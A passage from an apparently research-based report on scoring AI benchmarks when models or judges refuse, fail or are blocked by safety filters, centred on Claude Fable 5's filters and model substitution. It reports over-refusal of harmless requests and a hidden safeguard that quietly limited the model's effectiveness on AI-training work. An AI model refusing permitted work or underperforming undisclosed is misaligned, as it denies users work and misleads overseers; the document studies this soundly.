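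An evaluator can also restrict the comparison to items that both models answered. Here both models score 90% on the 70 easy items, which correctly shows a tie. But this doesn't measure performance on the hard items, and the shared set shrinks as more models are added. If ten models each decline a different 5% of the items, only half the test remains.

Recent research still uses the answered-only rule. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models how responsible or blameworthy people in short stories were for a bad outcome. They exclude invalid outputs from the accuracy figure. They also compare how the model and human annotators rank the people in each story, and a single invalid output removes the whole story from this comparison. If 5% of outputs are invalid at random, about 14% of the rankings for three-person stories are lost (1 −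 0.95³). The two measures therefore need separate coverage figures.

Strict accuracy is the better headline figure for someone choosing a model to do a job, because a refused task is left undone whatever the reason. However, it gives only a lower limit on the model's ability. Answered-only accuracy is useful alongside it, but readers can't interpret it without the coverage (the share of tasks the model answered).

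### Which failures to retry

A fair rule for retries separates faults in the connection or the server from the model's own behaviour. Mizan applied a short written policy of this kind to all 27 models it tested. The harness retries temporary failures. If a model refuses the same item every time, the refusal counts as a failure, and the report also lists it separately as an excessive refusal.

The harness first allows 2,048 tokens. If the reply is empty or a temporary error occurs, it tries up to twice more with a limit of 8,192 tokens, pausing between attempts. It logs every recovery, so readers can see which answers needed a second attempt.

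An empty reply may be a refusal, but the harness retries it before anyone has checked why it was empty. Suppose a model refuses a question half the time, at random, by returning an empty reply. A user who asks once would get an answer 50% of the time, but a harness that allows two retries would get one 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³). Reading the status flag before retrying would prevent this. If a model refuses a question only some of the time, the evaluator should use planned repeats to measure how often.

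Failing to retry can be just as misleading. Two of Mizan's published runs scored near zero on one half of the test, one of them below what random guessing would give, while the same model did well on the other half. Alseelawi and Aljumaily traced this to technical failure, publicly withdrew both runs and tested the models again. JMed48k's rule would have counted such errors as wrong answers. That makes the denominator simple, but the score then partly measures how reliable the provider's servers were during the test.

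Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* currently allows up to 30 attempts after a technical failure. Staff review every question that fails on all attempts, and the company does not publish results affected by persistent failures. If every available service blocks a question to a closed model, the model's score may fall, though the company says the effect is not material. On the company's test of long PDF documents, every model has exactly 500 attempts, and errors and missing attempts score zero.

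Time limits show why each test needs its own written rule. On one coding test, Artificial Analysis stops the agent when time runs out and grades the files as it left them. AI Stupid Level drops a reasoning session that exceeds its time limit, which can be up to 90 minutes, but in its coding tests a model that uses its whole output allowance without answering fails the attempt. An agent that runs out of time could receive partial credit, no credit or no score.

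The following rules are a reasonable starting point.

| Cause | Retry? | If the answer is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Network or server error | Yes, up to a fixed number of times | Withhold the result, or report the gap |
| Time or token limit that is part of the test | No | Count as wrong, or grade the unfinished work |
| Unreadable text | No, but check the parser | Count as wrong |
| Safety refusal or filter block | No | Count as wrong in strict accuracy and report the number |
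| Admission of not knowing | No | Apply the test's own rule for declining |
| Judge refuses to grade | Use another judge or a person | Report the range of possible scores |

The evaluator should set the rules for handling refusals, invalid outputs and failed runs before the evaluation starts. Otherwise, they could retry a favoured model's failures but not those of other models, and the final scores would not show it.

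### Knowledge tests: when a guess pays

For some questions, "I don't know" is a better reply than a wrong answer. Strict accuracy gives both of them zero, so a model can only gain by guessing. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, built a test of 6,000 difficult factual questions that takes marks away for wrong answers. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident. A judge then sorts each reply into correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The score, which runs from −100 to 100, is:

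Index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

A partially correct or missing answer neither gains nor loses a point. A model that gets half the questions right and half wrong scores zero, the same as one that declines every question.

When a guess is worthwhile depends on the size of the penalty. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points and declining earns nothing. If the model has a probability q of being right, answering is worth this much on average:

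q − λ(1 − q)

This is above zero when q is greater than λ / (1 + λ).

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answering pays if confidence is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1/3 | 25% |
| 1 (AA-Omniscience) | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

An evaluator can also choose a confidence threshold t first and set the penalty for a wrong answer at t / (1 − t), which encourages answers only above that threshold. A threshold of 95% needs a penalty of 19. The prompt should state the penalty, since whether a model should answer at 60% confidence depends on it.

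Guessing can move the two kinds of score in opposite directions. Suppose the model with 60 right, 10 wrong and 30 missing answers had guessed on all 30, with a 25% chance of being right each time. On average, it would gain 7.5 right answers and 22.5 wrong ones. Its strict accuracy would rise from 60% to 67.5%, but its index would fall from 50 to 35.

The penalty changed the ranking of real models. GPT-5, at high reasoning effort, answered 39% of the questions correctly, a share that only Grok 4 matched. But it answered 81% of the remaining questions wrongly, which is about 49% of the whole test, so its index was roughly −10. Claude 4.1 Opus answered 36% correctly but had the highest index of the 36 models, at 4.8.

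Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth, because only three models scored above zero. Even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions, but the example shows that readers need the accuracy as well as the index.

Artificial Analysis, which runs the test, now counts two figures from it in its overall Intelligence Index. Accuracy carries 10% of the index, and one minus the hallucination rate carries 5%. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that are not fully correct, including refusals. A model that declined every question would still get all 5 points for the second figure, while a model with 40% accuracy and a 50% hallucination rate would score 6.5 in total (4 + 2.5). For the second model, answering one more question raises the expected total only if its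 confidence is above about 59%, so separating the two figures has not removed the incentive to decline when unsure.

### Questions with no good answer

RefusalBench tests whether models decline to answer when the text they must rely on is faulty. Its developers started with questions that leading models could answer from a passage, then altered the question or the passage. For example, a passage might give a company's revenue as both $10 million and $12 million. If the alteration is slight, the question is still answerable and the model should answer it.

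Muhamed and colleagues report two error rates for this decision. A missed refusal is an answer to a question the model should have declined, and a false refusal is a refusal of a question it should have answered. On the version with one passage per question, GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the necessary refusals but wrongly declined more than 60% of the answerable questions.

About two-thirds of the items in this version call for a refusal, so a model that declined everything would make the right decision about 67% of the time and could look good on that figure alone. The benchmark also checks whether the model gives the right reason. GPT-4o did so in only 54.1% of cases, which suggests that much of its apparent skill came from general caution.

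### Safety tests need harmless questions

Many safety tests send only harmful requests and report the share that the model refuses, so they don't measure how often it refuses harmless ones. Zhang and colleagues, whose four small open models were discussed earlier under repeated runs, used 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on the same themes. The table gives the refusal rates when look-alike characters disguised the text, and the last two columns show the harmful rate minus the harmless rate.

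| Model | Harmful, disguised | Harmless, disguised | Difference, disguised | Difference, plain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99% | 99% | 0 points | 82 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91% | 30% | 61 points | 81 points |
| Tülu 3 8B | 93% | 48% | 45 points | 79 points |
| Mistral 7B | 91% | 63% | 28 points | 37 points |

A test with only harmful requests would rank Llama first, with the other three close behind. The harmless requests show that Llama refused every disguised request, even harmless ones. That may be a reasonable policy, since few ordinary users write that way, and Zhang and colleagues take no position on it. They argue that the usual score cannot distinguish a model that recognises harm from one that reacts to the format.

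The usual score can also miss an improvement that shows up only in responses to harmless requests. The researchers followed one published training process through its successive stages. Refusals of disguised harmful requests went from 99% to 94%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests grew from 20 to 46 points, which means that refusals of harmless requests fell from 79% to 48%.

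Two further controls help explain refusals. Attack prompts usually tell the model that the text is in code, so the researchers also sent plain text with the same instructions. The instructions made two of the four models worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, while the strange characters had this effect on a third. The second control checks whether the model can read the disguised text. Mistral refused every request in mathematical bold letters, harmful or harmless, but it could not decode any of them, so those refusals are not evidence of how it judges harm.

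These results come from models with seven or eight billion parameters and mainly one kind of disguise, so the percentages may not apply to larger systems. Whatever the percentages, a test should include harmless questions, because a program that refuses everything would get a perfect score if all the requests were harmful.

Technical faults are also more dangerous in a safety test. An empty reply usually lowers the score in a knowledge test and somebody investigates, but in a safety test the harness may record it as a refusal and raise the score. Zhang and colleagues found twelve faults in their own measurements, six of which made the models look safer than they were. Evaluators should therefore count technical failures separately, never as safe behaviour.

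### When the judge declines to grade

A verdict can also be missing because the judge refused or gave an unreadable reply, even when the tested model's answer was readable. In *JudgeSense*, one task asks which of two passages better answers a medical query. Claude Sonnet declined 24.7% of the calls in this task and gave unreadable replies to another 22.4%, so nearly half of its calls produced no verdict. Claude Opus 4.7 declined 5.1%, and the other 23 judges declined none.

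Leaving out refusals changes what the test covers. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that a judge is most likely to decline sensitive topics, so the missing verdicts are not a random sample. An evaluation could appear to cover a whole medical collection when the judge gave no verdict on part of it.

Suppose a judge has to mark 500 answers. It marks the 400 answers on ordinary topics, 340 of which are correct, and declines to mark the 100 answers on sensitive topics, 50 of which are correct.

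| Treatment of the 100 missing verdicts | Score |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 340 / 400 = 85% |
| Count them as wrong | 340 / 500 = 68% |
| Have somebody else mark them | 390 / 500 = 78% |

Counting a refusal as wrong is defensible when the tested model declined, but here it would penalise the model for the judge's behaviour. A second judge or a person should grade the unmarked answers. A second judge may be more lenient than the first, so it should also grade a sample of the answers the first judge graded, to check whether the two grade alike. If the unmarked answers can't be graded, the evaluator can still report the range of possible scores, which is 68% to 88% in this example.

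*JudgeSense* studies whether rewording the instructions changes a judge's verdict. Rewording can also change whether the judge answers at all, so a comparison restricted to answered items misses some of the effects of rewording. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore report how often exactly one of the two wordings led to a refusal, and how often both did. For example, if exactly one wording led to a refusal on 10 of 100 items and both did on 20, the judge refused 50 of the 200 calls, or 25%. If instead both wordings led to a refusal on 25 items and no item had just one refusal, the overall rate would be the same, but rewording would not have changed whether the judge answered.

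When comparing judges, they also repeat the calculation on the items that every judge answered under both wordings. As a worst case, they count every refusal as a disagreement. Unlike refusals, unreadable replies always count as disagreements, because the judge did finish a reply. Recording refusals as unreadable would therefore make Sonnet look less consistent than it was and roughly double its apparent rate of unreadable replies, from 22.4% to about 47%.

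## When a safety filter blocks the test questions: Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with automatic filters that check each request and block many about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, including benchmark questions. When a question was blocked, the evaluator received either a refusal or an answer from a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, depending on how they had accessed Fable 5. The evaluator then had to decide whether to count refusals as wrong answers and whether to include Opus 4.8's answers in Fable 5's score.

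In a small test, seconds0 sent 120 harmless multiple-choice questions on academic subjects to Fable 5, and its safety filters blocked 43 of them (36%). They blocked every question on high-school biology and 73% of those on virology. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* explains that Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model without these filters. Anthropic gave only approved partners access to Mythos 5, so independent evaluators could not simply test it instead.

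### Where each block was recorded

Most evaluators used the API, which lets programs send requests to a model. Others ran Fable 5 inside Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software.

| How the evaluator reached Fable 5 | What followed a block | Where the record was | How to miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| API, default settings | A refusal, usually with no text | A stop reason of "refusal" on a call that otherwise succeeded | Check only for error codes |
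| API, substitution switched on | An answer from Opus 4.8 | The response's model field, a marker in the reply and a list of attempts | Save only the text |
| Claude Code | Opus 4.8 took over, sometimes mid-task | A separate event in the log | Read only the final answer |

Caura.ai, a company whose PeerRank benchmark has models grade one another, missed some refusals at first. *Fable 5 out-fights every rival on the board* (2026) describes how the company's software logged all 110 calls to Fable 5 as successful, even though four replies were blank, including the one to a question about how a cell divides.

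In a later run of 200 questions, the software did label six of Fable 5's replies as blank, but it still included them in the average, with the scores of about 1 out of 10 that the other models had given them. Fable 5 averaged 8.35 and came third, 0.13 points behind Opus 4.8. Dropping the six blanks would raise its average to about 8.58 and put it first.

Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's harness, can also make refusals look like failures. By default, it scores a refused item, typically as zero, which the institute's *Fallbacks* calls "indistinguishable from a genuine failure of the task". Evaluators can configure Inspect to raise an error instead.

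Substitutions can be harder to count than refusals. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that once a substitute has answered in a conversation, the API may send later turns straight to it for about an hour. Those turns carry no marker because no model declined them. An agent can take dozens of turns on one task, so an evaluator who counts markers may greatly underestimate how much of the work Opus 4.8 did. Counting from the list of attempts is more reliable.

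Two other details can mislead a test harness. If a reply is streamed and the filter triggers partway through, the opening message still lists Fable 5 as the model. If the substitute model is overloaded, the API returns the refusal, so a run can contain blanks even with substitution switched on.

The prompt can also cause a block, whatever the question's subject. One filter targets attempts to extract the model's private reasoning, and Anthropic lists "reasoning" fields and scratchpad sections among the common triggers. Some harnesses ask for these. Anthropic recommends no substitute for these blocks and advises changing the prompt.

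The earlier advice to count a model's own refusals separately from filter blocks is hard to follow here because both have the same stop reason. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* says that a category field identifies the filter responsible, but the field can be empty, as it was for the four refusals that Caura.ai examined.

### What the evaluators reported

Artificial Analysis (*Claude Fable 5*, 2026) tested Fable 5 before its release with Opus 4.8 answering blocked questions, and counted those answers as Fable 5's. The blended score of 64.9 put Fable 5 first on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. Opus 4.8 replaced Fable 5 on about 8% of tasks overall, including 9% of Humanity's Last Exam and 2% of GDPval-AA, a test of office work.

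Diverting even 9% of the questions can affect a comparison. Fable 5's blended score on Humanity's Last Exam was 53%, and Opus 4.8 scored a little under 46% by itself. Fable 5's own correct answers could make up anywhere from 44% of the test, if Opus 4.8 got all the diverted questions right, to 53%, if it got them all wrong. So with blocks counted as wrong, Fable 5 might have been anywhere from slightly behind Opus 4.8 to seven points ahead.

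Vals AI, another independent tester, also used Opus 4.8 as a substitute because refusals were frequent, especially on biology and cybersecurity (Vals AI, *Claude Fable 5*, 2026). *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Vals AI also published scores that counted every refusal as a failure. The overall Vals Index barely changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%, but on GPQA Diamond, the test of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and from second place to 94th.

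The difference between the two GPQA scores means that Opus 4.8 supplied correct answers to 37.6% of the questions, so the filters blocked at least that many. They can't have blocked more than 44.4%, because Fable 5 answered 55.56% correctly. Fable 5 was therefore right on at least 89% of the questions it was allowed to answer, and its fall to 94th place was almost entirely due to the filters.

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) is a test of long professional tasks. In the main results, Fable 5 running in Claude Code passed 22.0% of tasks, compared with 24.0% for GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex and 15.8% for Opus 4.8 in Claude Code. Opus 4.8 did some of the work counted in Fable 5's score, but *Agents' Last Exam* does not report this beside the score.

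According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the evaluators also split the results by whether Fable 5 completed the task alone (22.8% passed) or Opus 4.8 took over (17.6% passed). The article says that about 35% of tasks were affected, but the figures are inconsistent. A 35% share would give a combined pass rate of 21.0%, while a combined rate of 22.0% implies a share of about 15%. The five-point gap is also not good evidence that the switch hurt performance, because with 152 public tasks its standard error is about seven points, even if the 35% share is right.

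The most extreme case was ProgramBench, which asks a model to reconstruct source code from a finished program. Machine Heart's *How Fable 5 Refused All 200 Questions Yet Still Ranked First* reports that Fable 5 refused every task. A chart in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* also shows a 100% refusal rate. Machine Heart adds that Fable 5 still topped the benchmark's ranking but does not explain how, so that claim needs better evidence. With every task blocked, Fable 5 would score zero unless Opus 4.8 answered in its place, in which case the score would be entirely Opus 4.8's.

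ARC Prize declined to run its private tests for a different reason, Anthropic's new data-retention rule.

### Can one number answer all three questions?

A reader might want to know what the underlying model can do, what a customer receives, or what Fable 5 answers on its own. Suppose the filters block a share b of the test questions and Fable 5 has accuracy f on the rest. On the blocked questions, the underlying model would have accuracy u and the substitute has accuracy s.

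Suppose the filters block 40 of 100 questions. Fable 5 gets 57 of the other 60 right. The underlying model would get 36 of the blocked questions right, and the substitute gets 32.

| Question | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| What can the underlying model do? | (1 − b)f + bu | 93% |
| What does a customer with substitution receive? | (1 − b)f + bs | 89% |
| What does Fable 5 answer alone? | (1 − b)f | 57% |

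The three results are equal only if the filters block nothing or both models would get every blocked question wrong. Otherwise, no single number can serve all three purposes. The accuracy on unblocked questions, 57 out of 60 (95%), is a fourth figure that serves none of them.

What a customer receives also depends on how they access Fable 5. Claude's apps switch models automatically, so the blended score roughly reflects what their users get. API customers who have not turned on substitution get only Fable 5's own answers.

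| Published result | What it tells a reader |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis, 64.9 | What a customer with substitution receives |
| Vals AI, GPQA Diamond, 93.18% | What a customer with substitution receives |
| Vals AI, GPQA Diamond, 55.56% | What Fable 5 answers alone, and what an API customer receives by default |
| *Agents' Last Exam*, 22.0% | What a Claude Code user receives |
| *Agents' Last Exam*, 22.8% | How Fable 5 does on tasks that the filters leave alone |
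| ProgramBench, 0% | What Fable 5 answers alone |

None of these results measures the underlying model on the blocked subjects. The best evidence comes from Anthropic's own tests of Mythos 5. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8 on skills such as writing exploits, while Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 because the filters passed the work to Opus 4.8. A blended cybersecurity score for Fable 5 would therefore have greatly underestimated the underlying model, and a safety evaluator who relied on it could have misjudged what would happen if someone got past the filters.

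Developers' own scores can also mix the work of two models. According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's published documentation shows that 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts at Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, switched to Opus 4.8 partway through.

### Why the untouched tasks are not a fair sample

Dropping the blocked tasks and scoring Fable 5 on the rest leaves its refusals out of the score. Fortuin and Fernandez (2026) did this for the software company Tessl in *Claude Fable 5 vs Opus 4.8*. Fable 5 scored 92.9 and Opus 4.8 scored 92.0 on 917 shared tasks, but the comparison excluded 26 tasks that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 completed. These included security reviews of ordinary software and routine analyses of biological data.

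Counting those refusals as zero would lower Fable 5's average to about 90.3. If Opus 4.8 did as well on the 26 tasks as on the others, Fable 5 would trail it by 1.7 points instead of leading by 0.9. Fortuin and Fernandez disclose the exclusion and call it the most revealing part of their comparison, which is fair. But a reader who saw only the headline scores would pick the wrong model for those tasks.

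The filters block tasks by content, so the remaining tasks cover a different mix of subjects from the original test. LatchBio, which runs biology benchmarks, tested the later Fable 5.1 and found that it nearly always refused tasks about pathogens but never refused those about model organisms such as zebrafish and mice. On TxBench-PP, one of LatchBio's benchmarks, Fable 5.1 answered only 7 of 100 tasks, so even a perfect score on those would be very weak evidence of how well it could do the other 93.

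An evaluator can't reliably predict from a task's subject alone whether the filter will block it. Endor Labs found no refusals across 200 tasks that involved fixing security vulnerabilities with Fable 5, although Fortuin and Fernandez had seen the model refuse to review a small web application for security flaws. The evaluator has to use the logs to identify which tasks the filter didn't affect, and these may differ in the next run.

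### The same model in two harnesses

LatchBio also found that the refusal rate depended on the harness. On its SpatialBench-Verified benchmark, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time in a harness called Pi and 16.8% of the time in Claude Code. If refusals count as wrong, the highest possible score is about 51% in Pi and 83% in Claude Code.

Pi produced more refusals than Claude Code on every benchmark LatchBio tried with Fable 5.1. With Claude Opus 5, Claude Code produced more refusals than Pi on all the benchmarks outside biosecurity. An evaluator therefore can't correct for the harness by subtracting the same amount from every model's refusal rate.

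LatchBio doesn't establish the cause, but its logs contain a clue. Outside the biosecurity tests, most refusals came after the model had started work, typically after four commands and about 1,900 tokens of output. In 40% of these cases, the model had opened a file in a format used for single-cell data. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the filters check everything the model reads, including files and search results. Two harnesses could therefore trigger the filters at different rates if they lead the model to open different files or show it different amounts of the same file.

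Some blocks in Claude Code may also never have appeared as refusals, because it switches to a substitute by default. That alone would not explain the opposite result for Opus 5. An evaluator who compares refusal rates across harnesses should confirm that both used the same substitution setting.

### Why Anthropic blocked so much, and what it changed

Anthropic made the filters broad on purpose. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked because its tests suggested that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Harmful and beneficial requests can look alike. For example, scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Training a filter to tell such requests apart takes time, and Anthropic chose to block too much at first rather than delay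 the whole model by weeks or months.

The blocks were therefore part of the product and not technical faults for an evaluator to retry, but the product kept changing.

| Date in 2026 | Change to Fable 5's safeguards |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Launch with broad biology filters. On some work related to building advanced language models, Anthropic limits the model's effectiveness without telling the user |
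| 11 June | Anthropic starts to make that last safeguard visible, with Opus 4.8 as the substitute |
| Re-release after a withdrawal | A new cybersecurity filter |
| 6–7 August | A narrower biology filter |

For the first few days, an evaluator could not have told from any log when the hidden safeguard was active. Zvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Anthropic's estimate that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic. It could have affected a much larger share of the prompts in a benchmark about training language models.

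The cybersecurity filter seems to have had a large effect on one benchmark. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that the re-released model scored 54.8% on APEX-SWE, a test of software work, about ten points below its June score. Almost all the loss was in diagnosing faults from a system's records, where the model fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. On APEX-Agents, which covers professional services, it barely changed, from 43.6% to 43.3%. Mercor plausibly attributes the loss to the new filter but does not report how many tasks went to Opus 4.8, so the filter's share of the loss is uncertain.

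In August Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the biology filter should block, and retrained the filter. The company says this reduced biology-related substitutions by about 85% across its products. The filter still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design. By then the substitute model for biology requests had also changed, from Opus 4.8 to the stronger Opus 5.

The 85% figure covers customers' requests, not graduate-level science questions, so an evaluator can't use it to update the GPQA result. Both of Vals AI's GPQA scores reflect the June filters, and the blended score also reflects Opus 4.8. Someone who repeated the test in September could get different results on both measures even if the underlying model had not changed.

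The snapshot's name does not identify the filter, so the report should give the exact test dates and, if the developer publishes it, the filter's version. It should also name the provider, because the August update reached Anthropic's own apps and platform first, with the Amazon, Google and Microsoft services to follow. Two evaluators could therefore have met different filters on the same day.

The substitution setting also needs to be exact, because under "default" Anthropic picks the substitute according to the type of block and can change those choices later. Naming the substitute in the request keeps it constant. To detect a change in the filter during a long evaluation, the evaluator could send a fixed set of harmless questions at the start and end, similar to the 120 that seconds0 used.

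### How evaluators scored Fable 5.1

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and both main independent testers kept using substitutes. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the model a blended score of 66 and reported that substitutes produced about 4% of the output tokens. Its comparison pages now include "Default Fallback", Anthropic's term for substitution, in the model's label, so readers can at least see that the score is blended.

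The 8% for Fable 5 was a share of tasks and the 4% is a share of tokens, so comparing them does not show that blocks had halved since June. If the filters block a tenth of the tasks, but those tasks take 1,000 tokens each and the others take 10,000, the substitute produces only about 1% of the tokens. A share of tasks is more useful to readers, since scores are usually averages over tasks.

Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) is clearer. It gives several scores both ways and, for two tests, the number of tasks on which a substitute helped.

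| Test | Substitutes' help allowed | Assisted tasks counted as failures | Assisted tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE Bench | 22.90% | 10.69% | 195 of 262 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 85.02% | 79.03% | 23 of 267 |
| Vals Index | 67.87% | 66.85% | Not stated |
| Legal Research Bench | 55.29% | 54.33% | Not stated |

An outsider can use the counts to calculate how often Fable 5.1 succeeded without help. On SRE Bench, 22.90% is 60 successes out of 262 tasks and 10.69% is 28, so Fable 5.1 succeeded on 28 of the 67 tasks it handled alone (42%). The success rate on the assisted tasks was 32 out of 195 (16%). The substitutes may be much weaker than Fable 5.1, or the filters may have blocked harder tasks more often, and we can't tell which from these figures.

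Nobody can therefore tell from this test how good the underlying model is at such work. It would have scored 11% if it had failed every assisted task and 85% if it had solved them all. On Terminal-Bench, the same calculation gives a range of only 79% to 88%, because the filters affected far fewer tasks. Vals AI published the two scores for the Vals Index and Legal Research Bench without the counts, so outsiders cannot calculate either the range or Fable 5.1's success rate on the tasks it handled alone.

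## What reporting standards ask for, and what evaluators publish

Evaluators mostly decide for themselves what to publish, as Vals AI did with its counts of assisted tasks. Several organisations have proposed standards for evaluation reports. The ones described here are all voluntary, and audits suggest that most published results fall well short of them.

### The main standards

The US government's standard, NIST AI 800-2, still seems to be a draft. NIST announced it in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The draft covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. Princeton University commented that accuracy is not enough as an objective and urged NIST to cover reliability too. In August 2026, NIST released a separate draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework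 for Evaluating AI Systems*.

NIST may still change AI 800-2, so the comparison below uses the July 2026 guide that builds on it, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (AAIMES). The network also publishes a series of posts by its members, including one from Canada on what evaluators should share.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a checklist for AI companies' reports on whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. The last column of the table is a template from Moghadasi and Ghaderi for recording a single run of an agent test.

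| Item | International Network guide | AAIMES Network post (Canada) | McCaslin and colleagues' summary checklist | Moghadasi and Ghaderi's template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Templates, and every change tried | System and user prompts | How the evaluator drew out the model's abilities, with one example item and reply | System prompt, or a digital fingerprint of it |
| Model and settings | Version, provider, temperature, reasoning effort | Version, temperature and other settings | Exact version | Provider, model name, temperature, output limit, date |
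| Repeats | Number of attempts and how they were combined | Confidence interval | Number of runs and a measure of uncertainty | Attempts per task and how they were combined |
| Randomisation | How items were split between tuning and the final test | Not listed | Not listed | Seed, if there is one |
| Scorer | Scoring settings and code version | Formula or code | Scoring method and the origin of the criteria | Grader version and any partial credit |
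| Judge | Full logs and a check against people | Version, prompt and extent of human checks | Model, grading process and any comparison with people or other judges | Grader version |
| Missing answers | Look for refusals when reading the logs | Only an example of what a judge might miscount | Not listed | Number of refusals, time-outs, loops, and tool and environment errors |
| Safety filters | On or off, and why | Not listed | Which were active | Not listed |

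All four cover the model version, the scoring method and some measure of repetition or uncertainty. Three also cover whether anyone compared the judge with human graders.

These documents are much weaker on randomisation. An evaluator could follow any of them and still repeat the mistake in *JudgeSense*, where a fixed rotation of templates revealed the right answers. Reporting a random seed would not have exposed the mistake, because the rotation was not random.

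None of the four tells evaluators how to score a refusal. The Canadian post and STREAM's summary checklist cover missing answers the least, though STREAM does cover safety filters. McCaslin and colleagues point out that without such details, readers cannot tell whether a low score reflects a weak model, poor prompting or a working safeguard.

Suppose an evaluator had tested Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond and followed the network's guide. The report would state that the filters were on, but the score could be 93% or 56%, depending on whether Opus 4.8's answers counted. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's template would add the number of refusals, but it has only one field for the model's name, so it has no obvious place to record a substitute model.

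The network's guide excludes tests of safeguards, including tests of refusals, which may be why it has no rule for scoring refusals. But models also refuse ordinary science questions, and tests that ask such questions are within the guide's scope.

*Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) contains 27 questions about a benchmark, covering who made it and when, what it measures, what data it uses, how it works and how far to trust it. The answers should include who or what judges the outputs. A factsheet describes the benchmark, so it can't replace a record of each run. Two evaluators could run the same benchmark at different temperatures, and the same factsheet would apply to both runs.

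Every Eval Ever is a data format for evaluation runs. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes fields for the prompt template, temperature, token limit and reasoning setting, and for whether the evaluator is the model's developer. The format can hold results for individual items as well as averages. Converters translate the output of three common harnesses, including Inspect, so evaluators who use those harnesses don't have to fill in a form.

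### What audits of published work found

Moghadasi and Ghaderi started their audit after trying to explain a gap of about ten points between two SWE-bench Verified scores for what appeared to be the same model. The two reports had used different agent software. The version label on the official software had since changed, so it was hard to tell which version one of the reports had used. Moghadasi and Ghaderi spent an afternoon reading and still did not know which score to cite.

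They then examined the papers that introduced eight agent benchmarks and four older benchmarks, including GSM8K. One auditor read each paper and its public code, and scored them 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of up to five kinds of information.

| Information | Average for eight agent benchmarks | Average for four older benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version, subset and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Agent software and environment | 0.44 | Not applicable |
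| Model settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Reasons for failures | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Overall | 0.38 | 0.66 |

Half of the agent papers gave no usable breakdown of failures, so readers could not separate time-outs and refusals from wrong answers. AgentBench was the exception, sorting outcomes into five types, including invalid formats, invalid actions and tasks that exceeded the model's context limit, and reporting how common each type was in each of its eight environments.

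None of the eight papers identified the exact build of its test environment. Several gave a label such as "latest", which the developers can later attach to a different build.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi attribute part of the gap between the two groups to the field for agent software, which does not apply to the older benchmarks. They published every score, so outsiders can check this explanation. Removing the field would lower the agent average from 0.38 to 0.36, so the field can't explain the gap.

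The marking was also uneven. AgentBench received full marks for model settings and SWE-bench received half, although both papers reported taking the most likely token at each step and making one attempt per task, and neither named the software that ran the open models. Marking AgentBench down to match would also give an agent average of 0.36, so the overall finding does not change. A larger limitation is that the audit covers the papers that introduced the benchmarks, some of them years old, so it does not show how much today's evaluators disclose when they use SWE-bench.

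Reuel and colleagues examined far more results in much less depth. They collected about 102,000 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, and used software to check which details came with each score. Their basic check requires only the temperature and token limit for an ordinary test, and adds the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run for an agent test.

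Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one of these details. The token limit was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. For agent tests, the plan and the limits were always missing.

Developers published fewer details about their evaluations than independent evaluators did. Reuel and colleagues found 180 cases where a developer and an outside party had both reported results for the same model on the same benchmark. On average, the outside parties' records contained 16.6% of the basic details and the developers' contained none.

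The 96.5% probably overstates how often evaluators leave this information unpublished. Software copied some of the records from leaderboards, and an evaluator may state the temperature on a different page. Artificial Analysis, for example, gives its temperatures in its methodology, so a record copied from its leaderboard alone could lack them. The figure is better evidence that these details rarely accompany the score, which is still a problem for anyone who compares scores from several places.

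Reuel and colleagues also found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. When more than one organisation had reported the same metric, 94 of 181 sets of scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. Some of these differences may be due to chance, which the threshold doesn't account for. Readers are unlikely to be able to explain the rest without knowing the evaluation settings.

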